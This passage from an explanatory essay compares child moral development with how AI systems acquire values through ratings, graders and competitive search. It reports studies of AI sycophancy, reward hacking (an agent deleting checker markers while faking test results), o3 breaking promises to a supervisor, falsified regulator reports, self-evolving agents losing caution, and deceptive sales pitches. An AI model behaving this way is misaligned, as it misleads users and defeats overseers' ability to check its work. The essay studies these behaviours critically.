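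Philip Cowan and colleagues suspected that many of these children were already between the two views before the lesson. They also objected that the final test came straight after it. They repeated the experiment with some children whose views were more settled, tested some of them two weeks later, and got nearly the same results.

Utech then tried to separate the effect of the woman's example from the effects of her reasons and the experimenter's approval of her answers. He tested 100 children aged six to ten, then tested them again three weeks later. Her example alone was enough to change their judgments, and approval never increased the effect. Her reasons helped children who judged by damage start considering intentions, but didn't help shift children from intentions to damage.

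That asymmetry is mildly encouraging for supporters of teaching, because it suggests that good reasons work better than bad ones. But children who already considered intentions partly stopped because an adult set a bad example. The children were also judging characters in stories, and a child can learn to call Henry naughty and still do what he did. Utech called for more research on how moral judgment relates to moral behaviour.

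### Reasons and rewards

In 1994 the psychologists Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow divided internalization into two steps. A child has to perceive a parent's message accurately and then accept it. Suppose a mother scolds her son because he hid a broken cup. He may think she is angry about the price of the cup, or he may understand that she is angry about the hiding but think she is being unfair. Grusec and Goodnow thought children would be more likely to accept a message if the parent's response seemed appropriate, if they were motivated to go along with the parent, and if they felt they had arrived at the value themselves. Experiments with taught robots have mostly dealt with the first step, since programmers usually build the robots to accept what they are taught.

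Martin Hoffman's work suggests how giving reasons could help with both. He distinguished three kinds of discipline: using power, such as smacking or taking away a toy; withdrawing affection; and induction, his term for pointing out how the child's act affected someone else. In his account, a child needs some pressure to pay attention, but too much makes the child think about the punishment. An explanation turns the child's attention to the person who was hurt, which arouses sympathy and guilt. Later the child remembers the reason but forgets who gave it, and so experiences the standard as his or her own.

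Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein found in 1967 that middle-class children whose parents used more induction tended to have more developed consciences. The causation may run the other way, since considerate children are easier to reason with. The explanation also depends on the child being able to feel sympathy, so it is less useful for a machine that lacks the social drives Byrnes describes.

Jonathan Freedman avoided the problem of cause and effect in an experiment he published in 1965. He told boys not to play with an attractive toy robot, threatening some severely and others mildly. Nearly all of them obeyed when left alone with it. Weeks later, a different experimenter let them play with whatever they liked. Most of the boys who had been threatened severely played with the robot, but only about a third of those threatened mildly did. The usual explanation is that the mild threat was too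 weak to account for the second group's obedience, so those boys decided they didn't much want the toy. The experiment was small and tested mild threats rather than explanations, but it measured how the boys behaved after the threat was gone.

Rewards can have a similar drawback. Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic rewards undermine altruistic tendencies in 20-month-olds*, gave some toddlers a material reward for helping, praised others and gave a third group nothing. When the rewards stopped, the toddlers who had received them were less likely to help than either other group. *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016) extends the finding to sharing in which children give up something of their own.

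The usual interpretation is that toddlers already wanted to help, and the reward replaced that motive. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) notes that toddlers, unlike preschoolers and adults, help whether or not anyone is watching or thanks them. Concern for reputation may therefore develop later, alongside an existing willingness to help. A reinforcement learner that starts from random connection strengths has no such willingness to replace, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's ordinary learner never did more than it was rewarded for. A model that has learned from human text may already have some willingness to help, which rewards could replace.

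Conversation may matter as well as explanation. Heyes cites a study of 10- to 15-year-olds in which moral reasoning developed further when parents asked for the child's opinion and checked that they had understood it. Six-year-olds usually can't extract the moral of a story, but they did when they had to explain the story to an adult.

### How ratings teach flattery

People who rate a language model's answers usually send it a great many verdicts and no reasons. If they prefer answers that agree with them, the model will learn flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. Even a slight preference can have a large effect. A reward model typically learns from pairs of answers and gives each answer a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

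P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose two answers are equally good except that one flatters the reader, and raters choose that one 55 per cent of the time. The reward model learns to score the flattering answer higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. Developers then train the language model to get high scores, with a penalty of strength β for departing from its earlier behaviour. If training fully optimises this objective, it multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.2/β). With β = 0.05, a model that used to flatter half the time would do so about 98 per cent of the time.

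OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o within days because the model praised almost anything users said. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. Before the release, some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but automated tests and trials with users looked good.

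Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to reconcile. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again, so developers who train on such ratings would reward flattery.

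A model that gives way to a user may be correcting a mistake rather than flattering them. Aaron Fanous and colleagues (2025) challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. In 44 per cent of cases a wrong answer became right, and in 15 per cent a right answer became wrong. A developer who penalised every change of answer would therefore get a model that resists correction, when people want one that changes its answers for good reasons.

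A model can also exploit a reward model's quirks in ways other than flattery. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model they had trained to do this and to conceal it, so that others could practise detecting such behaviour. In an earlier exercise with a similar model, three of four investigating teams worked out what it was doing.

### A promise and a grader

Automatic graders now provide much of a model's training, and models have learned to game them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results into their code or playing down problems. It is harder to tell whether a well-behaved model shares its developers' aims or only seeks a high score, because both kinds behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

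Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained them on opposite sets of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader prefers some feature f and the developers or users prefer the alternative. The other set reverses the preferences. If R is how often a copy's work has the feature, then

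grader gap = R(grader prefers f) − R(grader prefers the alternative)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed an AI acting on those wishes, so the model had no example to imitate.

The researchers needed the conflict because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law required a certain style of code. The model inferred that the leadership endorsed EU law, so it adopted the style.

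They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one long reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. Some documents were about matters of taste in code, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and left the grader out, the gap changed comparatively little. So the later versions had become more responsive to graders specifically, not just better at acting on what the documents taught them.

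Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found it couldn't finish the task without it. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished |
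|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the right-hand column, the late version is the more honest of the two. An evaluator who tested the models only where honesty was rewarded would conclude that training had improved o3's character, although it had also made o3's honesty depend much more on the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports a similar result in a test where the model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

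To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of another model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, they could correctly tell from the measurement whom each copy was trained to please. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards had a gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

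Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and the documents may have favoured one party in ways the researchers didn't notice. They also didn't test any model that people had carefully taught. The experiment is evidence about how long training with automatic grading affects a model, and a supporter of human teaching could fairly say it shows why learners need more than grading.

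However, a learner can also pursue a caregiver's approval for its own sake. If the tidying robot's parents praise honesty, a year of praise might teach it to be honest or to work out what parents praise. One could find out which by teaching two copies of the robot opposite things. The first would learn that the parents had secretly come to prefer not to hear about breakages, while the rest of the household still wanted to know. The second would learn the reverse. If both copies admitted to breakages equally often, the robot's honesty would no longer depend on its teachers' approval.

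### Explaining reasons to a model

Anthropic's constitution assumes that a model which understands the reasons for good conduct will behave better in new situations than one trained on conduct alone. Some evidence supports this. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to reason about a short set of principles against acting covertly. In tests mostly unlike its training, its rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

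That training also rewarded good behaviour, so we can't attribute its results to the principles alone. Højmark and colleagues also found that the training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. A model that has learned the principles may still use them to work out what a grader wants.

Better evidence that explanations matter comes from inoculation prompting. Some training tasks accidentally reward cheating, and a model that learns to cheat on them may start to misbehave elsewhere. Developers can reduce this effect by telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable on those tasks, even though the model is still rewarded for it. According to Højmark and colleagues, the technique is only a partial remedy and can still produce undesirable generalization.

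Neither result directly compares giving reasons with rewarding conduct alone. To make that comparison, developers would have to train two copies of a model on the same good answers, give only one of them the reasons, and then use contrastive documents on both. Utech's experiment with children comes closer to this than either language model study, and in that experiment the benefit of reasons depended on which view the reasons supported.

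### Whose values

All this assumes that the teacher's values are worth having. Children also learn aggression from adults. The Association for Psychological Science's *Learning Through Observation* describes Bandura's best-known experiment, in which children who had watched an adult beat an inflatable clown doll went on to do the same. Teachers can also pass on prejudice without meaning to. Allison Skinner and colleagues reported in 2017 that preschoolers who saw adults act warmly towards one stranger and coldly towards another preferred the first, though nobody had criticised the second.

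Language models can pass on traits even less visibly. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those lists. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before the training. Harmful dispositions spread in the same way, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations. The effect depended on the teacher and pupil starting from the same model, or a very similar one. This complicates plans to have language models write training data for their successors, because a person could read all of the data and find nothing wrong.

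Human raters have their own slant. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that training on human feedback had moved the models of the time towards the opinions of liberal, educated and well-off Americans. People will disagree about whether this was an improvement, but the developers had not asked the public to choose.

### Several teachers

One reply is to give the learner more than one teacher. In the second half of Schleihauf and Hoehl's experiment, the other experimenter got a marble out of the box without any useless steps. When the kind experimenter showed this shorter method, children performed the useless steps no more often than children who had never seen them. When the unkind experimenter showed it, children kept performing more of the useless steps they had learned from the kind one. The children had ignored the teachers' characters when they knew only one way to open the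 box, but took them into account once they knew two.

Children also keep track of who is reliable. In a 2004 study by Melissa Koenig and colleagues, three- and four-year-olds heard one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them incorrectly. The children then preferred to learn new words from the accurate adult. This ability takes time to develop. Kathleen Corriveau and Paul Harris found that three-year-olds kept trusting a familiar teacher who had made mistakes, whereas five-year-olds were more willing to switch to an accurate stranger. Young learners may therefore need protection from bad teachers before they can benefit from choosing among teachers.

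Some children go further and reject something everyone at home has taught them. Karen Hussar and Paul Harris interviewed children between six and ten who had become vegetarian in families that ate meat. The children mostly said they didn't want animals to suffer. Their parents had presumably taught them to be kind to animals, and they applied the lesson more consistently than their parents did. Someone who regards eating meat as harmless would call this a failure of teaching, so the freedom to question a teacher helps only if the learner has some good values to judge the teaching by.

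Developers can also consult more people. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. The model they trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and was about as capable. But teachers can share a prejudice, and a vote won't remove one that most of them hold.

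Conflicting teachers create a further risk for a learner that seeks approval. Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large language models tended to give the opinions suggested by users' descriptions of themselves. A model that has learned from millions of people who disagree can please most of them by telling each person what they already think. If the mother wanted to hear about every broken cup and the father preferred not to, the tidying robot could likewise adjust its reports to suit each parent. The family could test for this by asking it about the same cup twice, once with each parent in the room.

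## What competitive search has produced

A search can produce bad conduct because of the competition or because of the measure of success. In the tidying tournament, variants that hide broken cups win because the engineers score only the floor. A single robot trained on that score could also learn to hide cups, so the problem is the score, not the competition. If the engineers instead put two robots in each house, scored each on its own half of the floor, and copied the winner, the competition itself would reward harm, because a robot that pushed rubbish into the other half would both clean its own floor and dirty its rival's.

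Most reported cases look more like the hidden cup. For a few, nobody has run the comparison needed to tell.

### Circuits, organisms and hide-and-seek

Researchers who evolve programs have long swapped stories about unexpected results. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects the best of 90 submissions. A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), adds 26 stories from machine learning and retells some of the old ones.

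Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an electronic circuit that would produce a steady wave. They varied the connections between components and rewarded any signal that looked strong and stable over two thousandths of a second. One circuit scored almost perfectly without generating a wave. It had become a radio receiver and was amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The circuits never interacted with one another, so the failure came from how they were scored.

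Competition played a larger part in an experiment by Claus Wilke and colleagues, who tried to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. They tested each mutant alone and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because competition between the programs favoured speed and the programs had evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test and stop copying while it lasted. The programs didn't understand what a test was, so an agent can behave differently in front of its examiners without planning to deceive them.

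In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) set two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. They rewarded one team only for hiding and the other only for finding. Six phases of strategy emerged, each a response to the other team's last advance. For example, after hiders built shelters, seekers used ramps to get over the walls.

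Some of the later strategies exploited faults in the simulated physics. Seekers stood on a box and "surfed" it to the hiders' shelter, and hiders pushed ramps out through the edge of the world. In an early version with no boundary, hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it indefinitely. A lone agent with a hard enough task might have found the same faults, but here each team's success gave the other a reason to keep looking. Team-mates also learned to coordinate, since they won or lost together.

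### Evolving the obstacle course too

A program called POET, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, is a good example of open-ended search because it invents the tasks as well as the agents that solve them. The agents are simulated two-legged walkers, seen from the side, and each has its own obstacle course. A walker scores points for moving forward and loses them for falling over. POET is a working version of the search for environments that Clune favours. It starts with flat ground and repeats four steps:

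1. It copies a course whose walker is doing well, and changes it slightly by widening a gap, say, or adding taller stumps.
2. It tests the existing walkers on the new course. It keeps the course only if they find it neither trivial nor hopeless, and prefers courses unlike those it already has.
3. It trains each walker on its own course, by trying small random changes to the walker's connection strengths and moving towards those that score better.
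4. It tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The takeovers mattered a great deal. One walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along with a knee bent under it, which worked well enough that further training didn't get it to stand up. A copy went to a course with stumps and learned to stand to get over them. When the upright walker returned to the flat course, it beat the shuffler and replaced it. POET also produced courses that walkers couldn't master when trained on them from scratch.

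*Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that the original version still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation. The later version uses a more general test of novelty, in which a course counts as new if it changes how the existing walkers rank against each other. A course that only makes every walker a bit slower doesn't count.

POET is competitive, since walkers displace one another, but it produced no antisocial behavior. Each walker runs its course alone and can't trip a rival or lie about its score. This is mild evidence that competition is harmless when the competitors can't affect anyone else, but it doesn't show how a POET agent would treat people. If a second, helpless walker had been lying across the path, a score for distance would have rewarded climbing over it.

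### A program that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a more recent search that varies the code of a programming agent. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

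The search begins with one simple agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round, it picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. The parent reads the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code, leaving the language model unchanged. The resulting child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

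An agent is more likely to become a parent if it scores well and has few children already. Roughly,

weight = s / (1 + c)

where s is its score and c is how many children it has. An agent that solves 50 per cent of its test problems and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 20 per cent and has none gets 0.20. So the search often builds on mediocre agents, and the best one it found on a standard set of programming problems had ancestors that did worse than their own parents.

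After 80 rounds, the share of those problems solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The improvements included finer editing tools and making several attempts, then choosing the best. They seem to have been real, since the evolved agent also solved 28.9 per cent of a second set of problems not used in its evolution, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original agent. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments and found no sign of malicious behaviour.

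The reward hacking occurred in a separate run with a different score. The language model sometimes wrote as if it had used a tool, including results of tests it had never run. Zhang and colleagues wanted the search to fix this. Their software added special markers to the log whenever an agent actually used a tool. A checker then looked for those markers in the model's ordinary text, where they could appear only if the model was imitating the log. The maximum score was 2.

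One line of agents reached a score of 1.67 honestly, partly by removing invented results from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes by deleting the markers the checker looked for, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The model could still invent test results, but the checker could no longer detect them.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checker's code from the agents while the agents rewrote themselves, and found that this sort of cheating was more common when they left it visible. That suggests the measure caused the cheating. The agents didn't interact, and a single program that kept rewriting itself to raise this score could have made the same deletion. Selection then spreads the cheat, because by the rough rule above, an agent scoring 2.0 is about 1.2 times as likely to become a parent as one scoring 1.67 with the same number of children, and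 its children inherit a log with no markers.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one such cheat can dominate a population and make the rest of the search worthless. Its remedy is to have a separate agent read each candidate's code and bar the cheats from becoming parents.

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't alter its own rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Newer systems such as Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. That would favour an honest agent whose descendants keep improving over a cheating agent whose line can't improve further, provided that the score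 distinguishes between them.

### Mending the score and keeping the contest

When engineers find that a search has exploited a flaw in its scoring, they usually fix the scoring and rerun the search with the same competition. If competition were the main cause of the problem, this fix shouldn't help much.

A search can succeed by exploiting errors in how its results are judged. A system called ACES used one language model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills each puzzle required, with the aim of filling an archive with every combination of skills. The writer began adding comments that claimed its simple puzzles needed advanced skills, and the labeller assigned the skills the comments claimed. The researchers then gave the labeller only the code, so that its labels had to be based on the puzzles themselves. In Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for prompts that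 make a language model give unsafe answers, many of the winning prompts won only because the scoring program misjudged the answers. Dharna and colleagues report that a judge that compared answers was harder to exploit than one that scored each answer alone.

But each repair closes only one loophole. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a long text a language model should keep in memory, within a fixed budget. One program raised its score by returning a list of the wrong length, which the evaluator never checked against the budget. The search later found a different cheat that exploited the same kind of unenforced rule. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians who use Google DeepMind's evolutionary system AlphaEvolve, reports that reward hacks remained common even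 after an automated critic had screened each experiment for known loopholes. One user found that the system had invented a new kind of list and redefined "length" for it.

Agents also find loopholes when they have no rivals. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeons of the computer game NetHack. It succeeded 40 per cent of the time, an unprecedented rate, without leaving the first level. It had learned to eat a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make nearby monsters take on random appearances, and to wait until one looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick. A better search can therefore expose a flaw in a measure that people had good reason to trust.

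### Agents that improve themselves without rivals

In a larger study, *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to an agent's safety when it improves itself by changing its model, memory, tools or workflow (the order in which it carries out steps and combines the results). They call the harmful results "misevolution". The agents did not compete with one another for customers or survival in any of the four cases.

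| What changed | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model trained itself on tasks it had generated | Safety scores fell in every model that had used self-generated data |
| Memory | A coding agent summarised lessons from three rounds of work | It refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4% |
| Tools | Agents wrote tools for one task and reused them in another | 65.5% of the second tasks went unsafely, with no earlier figure for comparison |
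| Workflow | A search looked for the steps that solved most coding problems | The system refused 5.6% of harmful coding requests, down from 36.3% |

The workflow result comes closest to competitive search, because workflow variants competed on their coding scores over 20 rounds. The winner used a method that seemed harmless. It made three attempts at each problem and combined them, favouring the more detailed solution. When the request was for malicious software, it therefore favoured an attempt that contacted a criminal's server over one that only printed a message. Refusals did not count towards the score, so the search did not select for them. When the researchers added an instruction about safety to the combining step, the refusal rate recovered only to 13.1 per cent.

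Memories led agents to misbehave even without any selection among agents. In one simulation, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 conversations. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, got a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. By round 60 it had become much less safe. In other tests, leading models given handwritten memories acted against the interests of users or their employer in more than 60 per cent of cases. One medical agent had learned that patients liked reassurance, and advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The same models never did this without memories. The handwritten memories were designed to be tempting, so the 60 per cent figure isn't an estimate of how often real agents misbehave.

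Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. The self-trained models became less safe even though the tasks they wrote for themselves contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, which was still below its original level.

So an agent can lose much of its caution without competing against others, if what it learns from doesn't take caution into account. This weakens the case for blaming competition whenever an evolved agent misbehaves, though competition might still have made the loss of caution worse.

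### Customers, voters and followers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested that more directly by training two small open language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. Each model wrote two sales pitches for a real product, and 20 simulated customers, played by another language model, said which they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch the majority preferred. They did the same with campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. In a second version of the training, which generally worked better, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

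The table gives results for that second version. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original model, minus 50 percentage points. The last two columns show how many of the trained model's messages another language model judged to contain misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other tasks).

| Task | Model | Gain (percentage points) | False before | False after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
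| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

These models were told to stay truthful, but one trained model told customers that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. Populist language also became more common in the campaign statements. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

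El and Zou's summary makes the link between higher sales and deception look closer than it was. It pairs a 6.3 per cent rise in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from two different trained versions of Llama. The 14 per cent is also a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, or about three more in every thousand. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate while winning almost no extra customers, so the false claims can't have produced many sales. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The largest rise in false content, in Qwen's social media posts, is harder to dismiss, since it amounts to about 32 more false posts among 1,024.

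El and Zou's main experiments don't establish whether competition caused the false claims. The audience saw only the messages, not the product description or the article, so it had no way to prefer the true one. A model trained to please people who can't check its claims is likely to make some false ones, even without a rival. The main experiments had no condition in which the audience could check the claims, and none in which a model only had to meet a set standard rather than beat a rival.

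A newer study, *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), has the same gap. In it, agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent had accurate information about its own abilities, but the client, another language model, saw only what the bidders told it. After a session, an agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. When those instructions contained nothing about deception, GPT-5's share of wins rose from 6 to 48 per cent, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64 to 78 per cent.

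But before the agents evolved, at least 84 per cent of the sessions where nobody had mentioned deception already included a falsehood. Each agent then revised its instructions only once, and nobody discarded the losers, so there was no selection. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that rare alternatives can't displace it once nearly everyone uses it. One revision can't establish that. A test would need many generations, with a few honest bidders added to a population of liars.

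Some agents got guidance to evolve towards honesty, and they also did well commercially, with Gemini winning every contract. But by the study's count, Gemini and Kimi made more false claims per session with this guidance than agents without it (about 5.3 against 3.7), though in fewer of their turns. Ying and colleagues interpret this as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires. It looks more like the guidance failed to make the agents honest, so the experiment provides little evidence about how truthful bidders would fare.

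### When selection favours cooperation

Competition can also reward good conduct. In the best-known demonstration, around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another many times. In each round, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

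Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, won Axelrod's tournament. Axelrod also simulated generations in which programs multiplied according to their scores. One exploitative program did well at first, then declined as the programs it could exploit died out, while Tit for Tat kept spreading.

This result depends on repeated play. If w is the probability of another round, a player who always cooperates with Tit for Tat expects 3 / (1 − w) points, and one who always defects expects 5 + w / (1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good as always defecting when w is at least 1/2. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating expects 5 / (1 − w²), and cooperating is at least as good as that only when w is at least 2/3. Below 2/3, exploiting Tit for Tat earns more than cooperating with it, even though the scoring is the same.

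*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) applied selection to language model agents. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In each round, a donor can see how the recipient has treated others and decides how much to give. The recipient receives twice that amount, so the group's total grows if everyone is generous, but an agent that gives nothing still ends the round ahead of one that gives five. The higher-scoring half of the agents survive, and new agents see the survivors' strategies before devising their own.

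The outcome depended on the model. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative over the generations and earned far more resources than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than GPT-4o groups. When donors could also spend resources to punish a recipient, the Claude groups did better still, but the others did not benefit. Even groups built on the same model sometimes had different outcomes.

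All three models faced the same selection rules and every agent started with the same resources, so competition alone can't explain why groups of one model became generous and groups of another didn't. The difference must have come from the models' own dispositions. The agents' options for punishing cheats also mattered, at least for the Claude groups. Every group could use reputation, but that wasn't enough to make all of them generous.

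*CoopEval* (2026) suggests why. It compared several ways of sustaining cooperation among language-model agents and found that knowing a stranger's reputation worked much less well than playing the same partner repeatedly. Agents sometimes gave reciprocity as a reason for their choices when they met the same partner again, but never when they knew only a partner's reputation. They even cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated with someone else than with one who had no history. Contracts worked well, and one well-designed proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate.

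A cooperative disposition can also hurt an agent's survival in competition. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in evolutionary prisoner's dilemma tournaments alongside classic programs, and varied how likely each match was to end. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even among hostile players, which was disastrous for their survival. Google's models exploited players who were too trusting and retaliated against defectors. A developer who chose between these models by their tournament scores in a hostile field would discard the more cooperative ones.

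In all these games the agents cooperate with one another, which might not benefit people. Through the same repeated play, two bidding agents that met every week could learn to stop undercutting each other, and the client would pay more. Repeated play would protect people only if they were among the players and, as Hendrycks warns, still had something to offer.

### How to tell competition from a bad measure

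Competition can itself cause harm, even when everyone is judged by the same score. Suppose an honest sales pitch can persuade at most 60 per cent of customers, and one with a false claim can persuade 65 per cent. If the developer keeps every pitch that persuades half the customers, an honest one can pass, so lying gains nothing. If the developer keeps only the more persuasive of two pitches, the false one can beat even the best honest one, because a contest still rewards a higher score after both pitches have cleared the pass mark.

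To separate the two causes, someone could repeat El and Zou's experiment with four groups of copies of one model:

- Rivals, unchecked: the audience chooses between two pitches and sees nothing else, as in the original.
- Rivals, checked: the audience chooses between two pitches and also sees the product description.
- Pass mark, unchecked: the audience judges one pitch at a time, and training keeps those above a fixed standard.
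- Pass mark, checked: the same, with the product description.

All four groups would need equal amounts of training. If D is the share of pitches with a false claim, the effect of rivalry when nobody can check is

D(rivals, unchecked) − D(pass mark, unchecked)

and the effect of a poor measure under rivalry is

D(rivals, unchecked) − D(rivals, checked)

If the second difference were large and the first small, the developer should fix the measure and needn't worry much about the contest. If rivals still made more false claims when the audience could check them, the contest itself would be doing harm. The researchers should also let the trained models interact, since Sheth and colleagues point out that agents with benign individual incentives can still settle into harmful behaviour as a group.

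An experiment with hens suggests that it also matters whether individuals or groups compete. Breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs can produce bullies, because a hen can outperform her cage-mates by pecking them. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir bred from the most productive cages instead. Yearly deaths in crowded cages fell from 68 per cent to about 9 per cent within a few generations, and the hens laid far more eggs. The cages still competed, but a hen that injured her neighbours now lowered her cage's score and so her own chance of breeding. The engineers with two robots in each house could do the same by scoring the whole floor and copying both robots or neither.

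## Whether taught conduct survives later task training

Muir's hens became gentler because he was more likely to breed from gentler cages. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, build a mathematical model on the same principle. They treat teaching and selection as compatible, because selection preserves whatever the environment rewards. If people supply the rewards, selection can preserve what people want, a process they call socialization. They also ask what happens when a socialized agent moves to a sandbox, their term for a training environment where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task. Minai expects early values to be hard to remove in such conditions, while Byrnes expects them to drift.

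### One verdict for every copy

The model tracks a lineage, a population of copies of one agent. In each generation, all the copies face the same situation, and each either completes its task or follows a rule of conduct. Suppose every tidying robot in a lineage breaks a cup. Pushing the pieces under the sofa keeps the robot on schedule, while stopping to put them where someone will find them is good conduct. The environment then rewards one of these choices, the same one for every copy. Each copy that made the rewarded choice leaves m copies of itself, and the rest leave none.

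In their main example, the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and conduct in the other 20 per cent, so a single robot does best by always choosing the task. But if every copy does this, the whole lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, which takes five generations on average. A lineage that divides its copies between the two choices survives whichever one is rewarded.

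Let p be how often the environment rewards the task, and f the share of copies that choose it. The lineage grows by a factor of mf when the task wins and m(1 − f) when conduct wins. Growth compounds, so the long-run rate depends on the average logarithm of these factors:

G(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest where its slope is zero, at p/f = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = p. The fastest-growing lineage therefore sends 80 per cent of its copies to the task and 20 per cent to conduct. If each success leaves two copies, it grows by about 21 per cent a generation in the long run. A lineage that sends 90 per cent to the task grows by 16 per cent, and after 100 generations it is typically about 85 times smaller. The first lineage grows faster even though each of its members succeeds only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

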